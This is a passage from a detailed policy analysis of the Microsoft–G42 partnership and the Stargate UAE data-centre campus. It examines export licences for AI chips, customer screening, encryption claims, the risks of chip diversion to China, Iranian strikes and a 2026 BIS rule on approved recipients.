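Microsoft would have to be willing to enforce the agreement. If a front company for a Chinese developer rented 750 chips through G42, Microsoft would have to find out, decide to act and prove its case to the arbitrators. As far as is publicly known, the American government could not start the case itself. Microsoft owns part of G42, so a large penalty against G42 would reduce the value of Microsoft's own shares. A G42 subsidiary also builds Microsoft's data centres, and Emirati public bodies are among Microsoft's customers.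 By the end of 2025 Microsoft expected to have spent over $4.6 billion on data centres in the UAE, and it planned to spend another $5.5 billion by the end of 2029. The UAE could easily act against those assets if a dispute became serious.

Microsoft has one strong reason to enforce the agreement strictly: it depends on BIS for permission to ship chips to many countries, and a scandal in Abu Dhabi could cost it far more than its stake in G42. This probably gives Microsoft a stronger incentive to comply than the threat of arbitration gives G42. It also gives Microsoft a reason to handle any breach quietly. Arbitration in London is normally confidential, so the absence of a known case is little evidence that there has been none.

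Congress has had limited information about these arrangements. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that the executive branch had still not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response.

### Builder, operator and sovereign layer

The partners divide the work much as the parties at the imaginary site did. Khazna, a data centre company that G42 controls, provides the buildings. Microsoft runs Azure in them and holds the export licences for its chips. Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, adds software and services for customers who need to keep their data under Emirati control.

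In late 2024 Khazna was building three data centres for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. Together they would hold 80,000 to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Microsoft planned to use mainly for running trained models. A year later Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 megawatts of capacity through Khazna and expected the first of it to come online before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*.

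CSIS noted that, as of 2021, G42 owned 60 per cent of Khazna, its building company, and the Emirati state telecoms company e& owned the rest. In February 2024 e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, which covered data centres. G42's promise to remove Huawei's equipment would not automatically bind another shareholder in Khazna. However, the ownership may have changed since 2021, and the memorandum does not mean that Huawei engineers work in Microsoft's server halls.

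Microsoft's capital spending suggests that it owns the chips it operates. It also runs the control plane, as the operator of Azure, while Khazna has the powers of a landlord.

Core42's part is harder to describe from public sources. It sells what Microsoft calls a "sovereign controls platform", built on Azure and meant to keep customers within Emirati rules on where data may go and who may read it. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, agreed to use it in 2024. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi government signed a multi-year contract with Microsoft and Core42 for a sovereign cloud (Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, 2025). Some of this data can't easily leave the country, because Emirati law generally requires companies to store and process health data there. Another G42 company, M42, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024.

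When Core42 signs up a customer to use Microsoft's machines, Microsoft therefore relies at least partly on Core42 to check who that customer is. The imaginary operator had the same problem with the ministry official who screened start-ups.

### The licensed chips

Microsoft says that licences from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of much newer GB300s. Smith called that approval a "first step" towards licences for other American companies and possibly for G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

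The A100 dates from 2020, so counting in A100s makes the numbers look large. Microsoft does not explain its conversion. If it used total processing performance, the measure in the export rules, an H100 counts as slightly more than three A100s. The first batch would then equal about 6,800 H100s, and the two batches together about 26,000. The combined total is roughly half the basic allocation that the Diffusion Rule would have given a country for three years, and only about 30 per cent of the capacity that Khazna was building for Microsoft in 2024. A single tenant could pass the threshold in the remote-access rule with about 3 per cent of these chips.

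BIS does not publish licence conditions, but sources described some of them to journalists. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) describes a licence that BIS approved in September 2024 for a facility Microsoft operates. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from Group D:5 countries and anyone on the Entity List. This covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered there. Microsoft also had to prevent people from D:5 countries from using the chips to train models. As with G42's promise about Chinese firms, the reported ban was on training, and the sources did not mention a ban on running finished models.

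It is unclear who received the first chips. Albergotti (2024) reported in *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* that the United States had approved a sale of Nvidia chips, including H100s, to G42 itself earlier that year. The report may refer to a separate licence or describe the same one more loosely. The difference matters because the licence holder answers to BIS for what happens to the chips.

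Since July 2026, Microsoft has been one of eight American companies that may import advanced chips for their Emirati sites without a licence, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). New shipments are therefore no longer subject to the conditions of individual licences, so Microsoft's contract with G42 matters more.

Model weights are probably in the UAE too. Microsoft says it uses its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and a chip cannot run a model without a copy of its weights. The second phase that Smith discussed in 2024 would have transferred weights to G42. Some of the most valuable closed models may already be in buildings that a G42 subsidiary built, but on machines that Microsoft controls.

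### What the encryption hides, and from whom

G42 representatives told CSIS that foreign governments could use laws such as the American CLOUD Act to obtain data from the Emirati system but couldn't read it. Under that act, US authorities can demand data that an American company holds abroad. Core42's software encrypts customers' data and uses Azure's confidential computing, in which a processor isolates part of its memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over a file, Microsoft could comply, but the file would be encrypted and the court couldn't read it.

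For stored data, the claim is sound only if Microsoft cannot get the keys. CSIS does not report who holds them. If Core42 or the customer keeps them in hardware that Microsoft can't control, an order to Microsoft will produce nothing readable. If Microsoft's administrators can unlock the service that stores them, a court could demand the keys along with the data. G42 presumably could not refuse a similar demand from the Emirati state.

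G42's claim is weaker for data in use. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that model weights could not be encrypted while in use, and he estimated that promising methods were at least a year away. G42's representatives made their claim about five months later. Both statements could be true if G42 was talking mostly about databases, because ordinary processors could already isolate a database's memory. But the phrase "all data" in CSIS's summary would then have been too broad for AI work.

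An assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot has to read a document to summarise it, so Microsoft's software must have the text in readable form at that moment. Isolated memory may still keep Microsoft's engineers from seeing the text, but the customer has to trust that the software does not send a copy elsewhere. An American order to alter that software would be far more drastic than an order to hand over a file. Remote attestation could expose the change if someone outside Microsoft knew what the correct software looked like and checked. Records of who logged in and when usually stay readable, however the documents are protected.

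If this encryption prevents Microsoft from reading a ministry's data for an American court, it also prevents Microsoft from checking whether the ministry is tracking dissidents. G42 is in effect promising its Emirati customers that outsiders can't see what they do, while also assuring Washington, through its agreement with Microsoft, that outsiders will know if those customers do something forbidden.

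These promises conflict less for large training runs. Albergotti reports that G42's data centres collect detailed telemetry (automatic measurements of machine activity), including changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is building a worryingly large model. Encryption doesn't hide these changes. A large training run typically occupies thousands of chips at nearly full load for weeks, and few other jobs do. However, Albergotti describes this monitoring as G42's, the company Microsoft is supposed to audit. Microsoft presumably has its own measurements from Azure.

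The telemetry is much less useful for detecting surveillance. A system that recognises faces in camera footage and a hospital system that looks for tumours in scans both run a finished model at a modest level all day, so an operator who cannot see the data would struggle to tell them apart. A foreign army that rented a small share of the machines under another customer's name would be just as hard to spot. Encryption therefore makes surveillance and military use harder to detect than a Chinese company's attempt to train a large model, which is the use American officials have worried about most. Microsoft has to rely on customer screening and audits to enforce the other bans, and an auditor without the encryption keys can only compare what the customer declared with how much computing it used.

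### The CSIS visit

The CSIS report is the most detailed outside account of the partnership. Its four authors, from CSIS, the research organisation RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, visited the UAE in October 2024 as part of a delegation. CSIS arranged some meetings through its own contacts. The Emirati embassy in Washington suggested and helped arrange others, which the delegation could turn down. The Emirati government paid for travel and accommodation for some members, but none from RAND. According to CSIS, the government did not pay for the research or the writing and had no input into the text before publication.

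The authors toured one data centre, a 21-megawatt site that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 also gave them documents listing its controls. These included the conditions of its American licences, extra checks on customers who train the most advanced models, and more than 100 controls from NIST 800-53, the catalogue that BIS later used in the Diffusion Rule. G42 said it had adopted the NIST controls voluntarily.

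The FedRAMP High level, which BIS later required, contains about 400 controls, compared with a hundred here from the same catalogue. G42's other policies may cover some of the rest under different names, but the number alone gives no reason to think that the site would have met the Diffusion Rule.

CSIS concluded that the controls were consistent with normal commercial practice. It found no evidence against the companies' claims but acknowledged that it could not fully verify them. A tour cannot establish much more, because a visitor can see that a hall has a locked door and a guard but cannot tell how many people have administrator accounts or whether anyone reads the logs. CSIS similarly notes that the effectiveness of such controls depends on technical details it did not have.

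Albergotti's sources described more demanding measures at G42's data centres. The computing equipment was physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, so an attacker who broke into the cooling controls could not easily reach the servers. G42 had hired contractors that work for the US Defense Department to test its defences by attacking them. Chinese nationals could not work there, which is stricter than the Diffusion Rule's test of past employers. The encryption met FIPS 140-2, a US government standard that Albergotti calls "military-level" but that many ordinary commercial products also meet.

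CSIS mainly questions whether commercial security standards are enough. Companies design ordinary data centre security against criminals and careless staff, but a site holding valuable model weights may have to withstand a foreign intelligence service. CSIS cites a RAND analysis which found that protecting weights requires much better security than AI companies and cloud providers currently have, in the United States as well as in the UAE. An American operator may be more trustworthy than a foreign one, but it is not necessarily harder to hack. Shortly before the G42 deal, an American review board sharply criticised Microsoft over a breach in which Chinese hackers reached the data of senior US officials.

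One G42 executive complained to the delegation that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to companies with looser rules. The executive wanted Washington to set one standard for everyone. The request is fair, but the complaint also points to a risk, because a company that loses business over its security measures has a reason to weaken them once nobody is checking.

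### The break with China

The White House liked the deal because it displaced Huawei, Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, though one of its representatives conceded that much of this equipment had already lost a lot of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and watched Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. This is better evidence than a promise, but the witnesses worked for a company that needed the removal to succeed.

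Albergotti's sources added that G42 had removed Chinese parts from older sites, including parts nobody had plugged in, and had built new sites only with hardware from "Western nations". That description can't be literally true of Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. Removing Chinese equipment addresses the risk that a supplier has left itself a hidden way in, but not the risk that a Chinese customer has a valid account on American equipment.

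G42 also sold its investments in Chinese companies. A senior representative told CSIS that it had "willingly" given up passive stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023 to make its position clear. The next month, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides.

In July 2024, however, Bloomberg reported that the stakes had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42, so he still oversees the Chinese shares as well as the company with access to American chips. CSIS concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. G42's defence concerns what G42 itself owns, and may be entirely accurate on those terms.

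How much this matters depends on the kind of diversion. A passive shareholding doesn't give anyone at ByteDance or Lunate a login, but it does give G42's chair a financial interest in a Chinese company that might want more computing power than it can legally buy. Customer screening should stop that company from getting it, but some of the screeners work for G42's chair.

CSIS offers two further grounds for doubt, both weaker. First, Lunate markets a fund with large holdings in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi. The fund tracks a stock index, so it would hold those shares whatever Lunate thought of them. Second, China did not publicly object when G42 removed Chinese equipment, although it has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. CSIS suggests that there may have been a quiet understanding, which is possible, but China could have stayed silent for many other reasons.

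Emirati officials described only a partial break with China. One told the delegation that decoupling was necessary in an "isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology. Another called a complete break "anathema". Several said they had chosen American partners because they believed American technology was ahead, which suggests that their commitment could weaken if China catches up.

### The agreement in 2026

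The partnership has kept growing. In July 2026 the Abu Dhabi government gave Copilot to another 26,000 civil servants, bringing the total to 35,000, according to The National's *G42 and Microsoft deepen partnership to keep sensitive AI data* (2026). On the same day a G42 company, Inception42, announced that AI agents built on its Catalyst platform would work inside Copilot, and that agents built in Copilot would work in Catalyst. Core42 supplies the models and infrastructure behind Catalyst, according to Zawya's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations*. The scope of an audit of G42's use of Microsoft's technology was fairly clear in 2024, but it is much less clear when a task can start in a Microsoft product, continue in a G42 one and return.

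Both companies emphasise that the data stays in the UAE, but keeping it there has become riskier. In March 2026, during the Iran war, strikes hit two of Amazon's data centre sites in the country. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. Customers that are not allowed to store copies abroad have to spread them between sites in the same small country. Microsoft has nevertheless committed more money. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend at least $10 billion in the region by 2030, partly on more data centres and backup cables.

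Much less information is available about the agreement itself. Microsoft says it has built a "strong compliance infrastructure" that follows industry practice and auditing standards, but it gives no audit results in its account. Nor does it say whether it has ever refused G42 permission to share technology, or what the joint compliance committee that Chavez described has found.

Microsoft was still a shareholder in G42 in November 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), but G42 now needs Microsoft less. In 2024 Microsoft was G42's most promising route to large numbers of advanced chips. Since July 2026 G42 and Core42 have been able to buy them without a licence. This permission lasts until 6 April 2027, when they will need fresh approval unless they have become American companies. G42 is also building Stargate UAE with other American partners. As reported,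 Microsoft's right to audit covers G42's use of Microsoft's technology. It does not clearly cover a cluster that G42 buys and runs for itself, and the ban on surveillance may not either.

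## Stargate UAE: Emirati buildings and American operators

G42 is building its biggest American project, a cluster in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Microsoft's security agreement may not cover it. The main safeguard is supposed to be the division of labour, in which an Emirati company puts up the buildings and American companies run the machines inside them.

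### The framework of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it. The two governments also promised to improve customer screening. They reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers".

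The campus is part of the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes joint commitments to protect critical technologies and a first gigawatt that meets "robust US security standards". A month later, American officials still had not decided on the security conditions for the chips or how to enforce the agreement, according to *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, a Reuters report in The New Arab that cites five people briefed on the project. Two of them expected a ban on Chinese technology and limits on employing Chinese nationals.

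In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg, reports that each side was to match the other's contributions dollar for dollar. The UAE can therefore withhold investment if Washington delays the chips, and the investments it does make put some Emirati assets under US jurisdiction.

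The two governments have since set up a working group chaired by the Emirati investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, and the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, Jacob Helberg. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* describes it as a forum for aligning the protocols that protect American AI. A forum can agree on rules for a site, but someone else has to inspect the site to check that it follows them.

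### Who does what

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. G42 pays for the site and its subsidiary Khazna develops it, with contractors such as ALEC, which belongs to Dubai's state investment fund. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the finished cluster. Nvidia supplies the servers, and Cisco works on the network and its security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is OpenAI and Oracle's partner in the American Stargate venture, but its role in Abu Dhabi is less clear. In January 2026 an Emirati minister put the cost at over $30 billion, about 50% more than the forecasts of the previous spring (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

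The phrase "OpenAI and Oracle operate" doesn't specify which company holds the administrator accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the company's partners but not their tasks. G42 says it is building the cluster "for OpenAI". Most likely, Oracle runs the cloud and OpenAI is its main customer, as at other Stargate sites. Oracle would then have administrative control, and OpenAI would control its own models and accounts within limits that Oracle set.

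If OpenAI rents the whole site, screening customers would be much simpler than at a site with many tenants, because a Chinese front company could not rent racks there. The company could still open an account with an OpenAI service and query a model, but it would not control the chips or get a copy of the weights. OpenAI would have to detect that account, as it would anywhere else.

The rest of the campus will probably involve more companies. By October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Each cloud company that moved in would bring its own customers and its own staff to screen them.

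### The reported split of the chips

The usual figures for dividing the chips come from a draft. According to another Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), the UAE would receive 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth, or 100,000 a year, and American companies that wanted to build in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would share the rest. Bloomberg's sources described the same split in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), but warned that the terms could change.

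At 2 kilowatts per chip, one year's quota would fill all of Stargate UAE. Bloomberg estimated that G42's fifth alone could amount to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. By comparison, the basic allocation for the entire country under the Diffusion Rule would have been about 50,000 H100s over three years.

The first licences did not follow the draft. In October 2025 Washington approved chips for American companies to operate in the UAE, but none for G42. It approved some for G42 a month later. A press report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts that approval at 35,000 chips, roughly a third of G42's annual share. The same report quotes Helberg calling the 500,000-a-year quota "obviously substantial" when members of Congress questioned him about it. The repost is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, an American official has publicly acknowledged the total.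 The one-fifth share still depends on what unnamed people said about a draft.

We can also infer little about physical control from the split. American companies could own four-fifths of the chips in the country and still keep all of their chips in Khazna's buildings.

### Lutnick's approved operators

A few hours before the two presidents unveiled the campus, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that the deal could undermine AI development in America. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed such concerns on X, writing that Washington would authorise a data centre with advanced chips, "in the UAE or abroad", only if it worked with operators and cloud providers that the US government had approved. His examples, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's release,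 he said that "American companies will operate the data centers". The National also reports that Schumer and seven other Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio the following Monday, asking for guardrails to keep the technology from Russia and China.

Lutnick promised different things in his two statements. In one, he said American companies would operate the data centres, which would mean that Americans hold the administrator accounts. In the other, he wrote on X that a site must "operate with" approved companies. An Emirati firm could arguably meet that condition by running the machines itself and renting some of them to Oracle. He also did not write that every approved company would be American, and a source told The National in the same week that "approved UAE entities" would get the chips they needed.

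Lutnick stated his condition in a post on X, and BIS did not make it a general rule. It may appear in individual licences, whose terms BIS does not publish. G42 and Core42 have been able to import advanced chips without a licence since July 2026, so an American operator is evidently not required at every Emirati site. Stargate UAE meets the condition on either reading, because Lutnick's examples included both Oracle and OpenAI.

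### What the operator can stop, and what the landlord keeps

Emirati advocates of the project overstate its security when they argue that the direct involvement of American companies ensures that the chips are "fully protected from diversion or unauthorized access" (UAE Preferred, *UAE Perspectives*).

If Oracle's engineers run the control plane, they can reject a customer, close an account, and refuse administrator rights to the landlord's employees. These powers can stop most of what a barred customer would try over a network, provided that someone at Oracle recognises the customer. They are much less useful against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware.

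Khazna keeps a landlord's usual powers over the electricity, the perimeter and any further halls. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs its parent company, G42. Khazna may therefore be less willing to resist the state on a tenant's behalf than an ordinary landlord that wants to protect its rent. If Emirati security officials put pressure on an American operator, a complaint to G42 would go to a company chaired by one of the most senior of those officials.

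Emirati officials may also come to see the operator as a security problem. In November 2026 Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, told a conference that the country must secure data centres "as sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to "every vendor with remote access to its systems", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was talking about the industry in general and may have been thinking of the firms that service cooling equipment, but his description also fits an American company that can shut down a cluster from another continent. If his council ever gained the power to supervise or cut such connections, it could interfere with the control that Washington relies on most.

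### Servers that are too big to steal

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accepted that the diversion of AI hardware to China mattered. But he argued that the problem was easy to solve with a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach, because the hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase".

He is mostly right about theft from a finished site. Stargate UAE is to use Nvidia's GB300 systems, which come in racks that hold 72 chips and weigh more than a tonne, so a thief would need a forklift to move one. The New Arab gives an estimate of 100,000 chips for the opening in 2026, which matches what 200 megawatts can power. Those chips would fill about 1,400 racks, which an inspector could count in a day.

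Sacks's argument is weaker for chips that haven't reached a guarded hall. The New Arab also mentions an organised ring that smuggled AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. A few days after the campus announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "little evidence" of his company's hardware being smuggled to China, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. A trader with a small warehouse in Dubai is a more promising target for smugglers than a fenced campus, and putting an American operator in charge of the campus doesn't secure the warehouse.

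The stronger reply to Sacks is that a Chinese company can use the racks without moving them, so an inspector would still find every one in place. Bloomberg's figures imply that each new chip is equivalent to about three to five H100s. A barred company would therefore exceed the remote-access rule's threshold of about 750 H100s with roughly 150 to 225 of the new chips, which would fill three or four of the 1,400 racks.

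Sriram Krishnan, the White House's other AI adviser, promised "rigorous security guarantees to stop diversion or unauthorised access", and "trust but verify" could include checks on accounts and customers as well as racks. But Sacks's example applies only to physical objects. BIS covered network access in a separate rule, which took effect 18 months after Sacks's remark.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

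When G42 runs machines itself, without an American operator, Washington has to rely on G42's own security system, the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 calls the system a "gold standard" but has published very little about how it works.

**Which chips it covers.** When G42 announced its licences in November 2025, it said that the environment would govern the use of the licensed chips (G42 (2025)). In a later announcement, G42 described it as the place where "advanced U.S.-origin semiconductors" in its infrastructure would operate. Cisco is to act as "technology integrator" inside the environment for a large cluster of AMD chips, according to AAP's *Cisco and G42 Deepen US-UAE Technology Partnership*, so Nvidia is not the only supplier. It is less clear whether the system covers chips that Oracle or Microsoft own in a Khazna building. G42 has also said that its November licences would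 speed up Stargate UAE, so it may own some of that cluster's chips. Those chips could then be subject to both G42's rules and Oracle's, and somebody would have to decide which prevailed when they conflicted.

**Who may enter or log in.** G42 lists physical and logical access controls, staff screening, "strict authorization protocols", continuous logging and ways of keeping regulated machines separate, but it does not explain who passes the screening. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the company bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres and screens customers and visitors. G42's announcements omit more important details, namely how many people have unrestricted administrator accounts, who approves new ones, and whether any American can see the list of account holders.

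G42's announcements do not make clear who validated the environment. In November 2025 G42 claimed that it was "approved under" the guidelines of the Commerce Department and BIS. This could mean that BIS examined and approved the system, though G42 could have said so directly. It could also mean that G42 designed the system to match American guidelines and BIS merely accepted it when granting the licences. In the later announcement, G42 wrote only that it had developed the environment "in close coordination with, and under the guidance of" both governments, and named no outside assessor. It claimed alignment with the "principles" of NIST 800-53, which is much looser than the yearly certification against FedRAMP High that BIS wanted under the Diffusion Rule. BIS has presumably seen far more than the public has, and it did grant the licences.

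Outsiders can currently verify almost nothing. To improve this, G42 has announced plans to confirm the location of regulated chips continuously and to track their use with cryptographic records, down to the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The plans are part of the UAE's membership of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. Helberg said the approach could be "unprecedented" and could reassure American policymakers about access to the clusters, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

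How reassuring the records are should depend on where they come from. If each chip signs its own report and sends it straight to an American official, G42's staff would find it hard to alter. If G42 collects the data and passes on a summary, the official is still relying on G42's account of itself, though a more detailed one than before. Token records also show how much work a customer did but little about who the customer was.

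BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* suggests that a careful customer should ask for details such as administrators' names, service logs, records of support staff's access, and backup locations instead of a list of famous partners. The customer should also ask for evidence from key ceremonies, the witnessed procedures in which people create encryption keys. A large customer could require most of this by contract, but a member of Congress would depend on BIS to have collected it and to share it.

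### Making the next shipment depend on the last

*U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes using the yearly chip quota as leverage. American officials would set the UAE's next quota based on how often and when chips have been diverted.

For the frequency part, officials would compare the number of chips that approved Emirati companies had bought with the number of suspected diversions to China, and adjust future shipments accordingly. The timing part is vaguer, but Hussain wants prompt intelligence assessments of when a transfer happened and what kind it was, so that Washington doesn't punish the UAE for legitimate deals with China involving older chips. He would add location trackers and a report from the UAE on the state of its chips after every shipment.

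The proposal has the advantage of using Washington's strongest leverage, its control over the next batch of chips. Hussain points out that the UAE has no other source of chips this good. With an explicit scale, G42 would also know the consequences of a lapse in advance.

But the number of diversions recorded depends on how thoroughly operators look for them. Suppose one operator checks its scrap every week and reports ten missing chips in a year, while another never checks and reports none. Judging them on frequency alone would favour the operator that never checks and give the other a reason to stop checking. Officials could reduce this problem by not penalising losses that a company reported itself, or by relying on their own inspectors, but Hussain does not develop either idea.

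Frequency is also a poor measure of harm. Ten thefts of one chip each would count as ten events, while a secret rental of 20,000 chips would count as one, and only if someone detected it. Copying the weights of OpenAI's best model would also count as one event, and reducing the next shipment would not help. The scheme suits smuggled hardware, which Sacks thought was the least likely kind of loss at a large site.

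The 2026 rule change has also made it harder to apply. When each shipment needed a licence, Washington could easily reduce its size. For companies that can now import chips without a licence, officials would have to threaten the exemption itself, which is a much less precise measure.

### Iranian attacks and a change of plan

Until 2026, people concerned about the physical safety of Gulf data centres mostly worried about theft or seizure. After the Iran war began that February, strikes in March hit two of Amazon's sites in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain. The company's cloud services in the region had still not fully recovered by September.

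In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter have since confirmed it, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. An American operator may lower the risk that chips reach China, but it probably makes the buildings a more attractive target for Iran.

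In the same report, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single large site. Officials were considering interceptors against drones and missiles, blast-resistant concrete, and underground halls. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The first phase would stay where it was, with extra protection. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, had said in May that the country would "harden what needs hardening". G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned but that it kept the details under "continuous review". Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final decision.

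Dispersal should make the system more likely to survive an attack, but it also makes the system harder to supervise. If the remaining 4 gigawatts were split among ten sites of 400 megawatts, Khazna would need ten perimeters and ten sets of guards, and an American inspector would have to make ten visits. The sites would have to exchange data over long cables, so security would depend more on encryption. Halls inside a mountain would also be much harder to watch by satellite, which is one of the few ways to check on a site without asking the host.

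Splitting the chips between ten sites would make seizing them slightly less rewarding. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so a government that took all ten sites would have trouble using them as one machine, though it could still run finished models on them without much difficulty. All ten sites would also be in the same country and have the same landlord. Dividing the chips between several companies, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend, would protect better against seizure than dividing them between sites.

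War also makes it easier to hide the theft of chips. After a missile hits a hall with 5,000 chips, someone has to search the wreckage and record which chips were destroyed. If foreign engineers have left the country by then, that person will probably work for the landlord. A few hundred working chips could be recorded as destroyed and removed with the debris, and no customer would notice.

The reported plan for military data could involve storing it on an American company's cloud, which would fit the promise to reserve computing power for approved providers. The data could equally be stored on machines that the UAE runs itself. Washington may accept the Emirati military as a customer, but it's hard to imagine the military letting an American operator or inspector examine what it is computing.

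### If the state took the site

If Emirati security forces entered the first phase of Stargate UAE and sent the American staff home, OpenAI and Oracle engineers abroad could still act while the network connection lasted. They could close every account, order the machines to shut down, and delete the model weights or the keys that decrypt them. A well-prepared state would prevent this by cutting the cables before its forces entered.

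The operator can guard against that by keeping the encryption keys abroad and requiring each machine to retrieve them whenever it starts. If a state cut the connection and then restarted the servers, it could not read the files on their disks. But machines that were already running would still have the keys in memory, and a patient engineer might extract them. The operator could therefore make the keys expire every few hours, so that the cluster would stop working soon after it lost contact with the United States.

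A cluster that shuts down when it loses contact would also shut down if a ship or a missile damaged a cable. Ministries and hospitals that depended on Stargate UAE would then lose it during a war, when they needed it most. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. A government with that much at stake is likely to demand machines that keep running when the cable breaks, but those machines would also keep running after a seizure. OpenAI and Oracle will have had to compromise between keeping the cluster running and shutting it down when contact is lost, and they have not announced how.

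Whatever they chose, the state would still have about 100,000 chips. Ordinary AI chips don't need their owner's permission to run, so local engineers could wipe the servers and load an openly published model. Washington could stop further shipments of chips and spare parts and target Emirati investments in American data centres. Those measures may well be enough to deter the UAE, but they would be slow to change how the chips were used.

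### The first 200 megawatts

The opening date has slipped, or at least become vague. In October 2025, G42 promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, gave the date as the third quarter of 2026, and more than 5,000 workers were on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By early 2026, ALEC had finished the structures and was installing the electrical and mechanical systems, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*.

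In May, after the attacks on Amazon, Al Otaiba said that the first advanced chips had reached the UAE and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). He did not say that those chips were for Stargate. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) later reported a first phase of 500 megawatts before the end of the year. The larger figure may include other buildings on the campus, or it may be wrong, since the same article puts Trump's 2025 visit in 2026.

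The third quarter ended without an announced opening. In late October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still gave 2026 as the target for the 200 megawatts, but called progress unclear and described the rest of the campus as only planned. By mid-November, no partner appeared to have confirmed that the cluster was running.

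## The July 2026 rule that replaced UAE licences with a list of approved companies

BIS licensed the first advanced AI chips for G42 in November 2025. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached the company eight months later, partly because officials in several departments had doubts about the UAE. On 10 July 2026 BIS published a list of organisations in the UAE that may receive the chips, and exporters can now ship to any of them without applying for a licence.

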